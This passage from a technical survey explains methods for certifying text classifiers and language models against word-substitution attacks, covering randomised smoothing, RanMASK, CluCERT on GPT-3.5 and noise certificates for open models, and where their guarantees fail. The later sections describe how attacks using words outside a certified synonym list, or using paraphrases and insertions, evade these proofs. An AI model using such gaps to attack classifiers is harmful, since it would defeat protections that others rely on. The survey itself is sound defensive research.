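They tested transformers with one to six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact model with four layers, on film and Yelp reviews. The blended planes certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method did with six layers, but there was little difference with one. Each proof covers moving a single word's vector up to a certain distance, so it covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within that distance. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage", which is consistent with the small size of these models.

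### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. If $\Pi_x$ is the distribution of copies of the text $x$ and $f$ is the original classifier, the new classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P_{z \sim \Pi_x}\big(f(z) = c\big)$$

An edit to $x$ changes only some of the copies, so it can't overturn a large enough majority. The certificate applies to the vote $g$, not to the original model.

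The methods differ in how they alter the text. *SAFER* (2020) replaces each word with a random member of a set of related words. Suppose the set for "film" is "film", "movie", "picture" and "feature", and the set for "movie" is "movie", "film", "picture" and "flick". The sets share three of their four words, so changing "film" to "movie" can change the answer on at most a quarter of the altered copies. *Text-CRS* (2023) makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones, because treating all synonyms alike is unrealistic.

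RanMASK, from 2021, hides words instead of replacing them. If it keeps $s$ of $n$ words at random and an attacker has changed $d$ of them, the chance that a copy contains any changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

Suppose a review has 20 words and each copy keeps four. Changing one word gives $\Delta = 0.20$, changing two gives 0.37 and changing three gives 0.51. If 920 of 1,000 copies get the right label, the true share is at least about 0.90 with 95% confidence. With two labels, the majority label can't change if this share minus $\Delta$ stays above 0.5. The difference is 0.53 for two changed words, so the answer is certified against them, but it is 0.39 for three, which is too low to certify. The result is uncertain only because the copies are a sample, and a vote over every possible copy would give the exact share.

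Hiding words protects against any replacement, not just synonyms, and this protection is sometimes too broad. Changing "delightful" to "dreadful" in a review can reverse the correct answer. If the vote was right about the original review and is certified against every one-word change, it is guaranteed to get the edited review wrong.

Voting also works only if the original model stays accurate on the altered copies. In the 2022 comparison that found interval bounds unusable on BERT, SAFER's ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its protection increased. That paper's own method reached certified accuracies of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp.

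### Certificates for large language models

Because smoothing needs only the model's answers, it can in principle certify a commercial model. *CluCERT* applies smoothing to GPT-3.5. The method shortens the text to its most important words, makes copies with random words replaced by synonyms, discards those whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a vote among the model's answers to the rest. Its certificates covered an average of 1.58 word changes on film reviews, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for RanMASK. Each text needs about 1,000 copies, so certificates are expensive when the provider charges by the query.

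The proof also has a gap. It assumes that two versions of a text produce the same copy whenever none of the changed words is kept. This is true when the other words are masked, but *CluCERT* replaces them with their own synonyms, so the copies can still differ if, for example, "good" becomes "great" and "bad" becomes "awful". The calculation also relies on an approximate independence assumption, and the number of changes covered refers to the shortened text.

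The mathematics result shows that something is wrong. As defined, a certificate for one changed word would cover changing 13 hotel rooms to 14, but a model that can do the calculation has to change its answer.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The certificates cover either random changes to formatting or random typing errors, odd characters and markup. If an example is certified, the model is guaranteed to answer correctly on at least 90% of such variants. This is useful for ordinary noise, but an attacker needs only one variant that fails, and a text with 60 million variants could still have six million.

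Even this weaker guarantee initially held for few examples. On classification tasks, the less strict of Zhou and colleagues' two formulas certified 8% to 9% of examples against formatting changes and 9% to 32% against the other changes, depending on the model. They found that random changes often shift a model's scores in a consistent direction, so they estimated this shift and subtracted it. The certified shares rose to between 17% and 56% for formatting changes and between 14% and 64% for the others, but accuracy on unaltered prompts fell by an average of 1% to 16%.

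None of these results gives a sound worst-case guarantee against synonyms for a large language model, let alone for a frontier model from 2026.

### The limits of synonym lists

A proof about synonyms covers only the replacements on its list. Jia and colleagues allow each word up to eight replacements, drawn from its neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, and use a language model to remove those that make the text much less likely. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 24,389 have no neighbours, so the proof does not cover replacing them, even where a good synonym exists.

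A list can also allow too many substitutions. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as the same word, which would make a model robust automatically. But because neighbours have their own neighbours, this linked 19,122 words into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their method instead allows only direct neighbours of the original word, though some of those are doubtful too, as in their example that replaces "best" with "better". A model that has to ignore such differences will lose some ability to judge the text, which may be partly why certified training lowers ordinary accuracy.

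The growth-bound papers describe taking neighbours from ordinary word vectors, not counter-fitted ones, so their lists may include opposites. Their attacks also take synonyms from sources including WordNet and HowNet. An attack that uses a word outside the certified list can succeed without contradicting the proof.

These methods mostly can't handle paraphrase, because nobody can list every acceptable way to reword a sentence and most of them compare texts word by word. Adding "Frankly," to the start of a review shifts every later word by one place, so a word-by-word comparison treats nearly the whole text as changed. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work in 2019, and Bouri and colleagues still listed deletions as future work in 2026.
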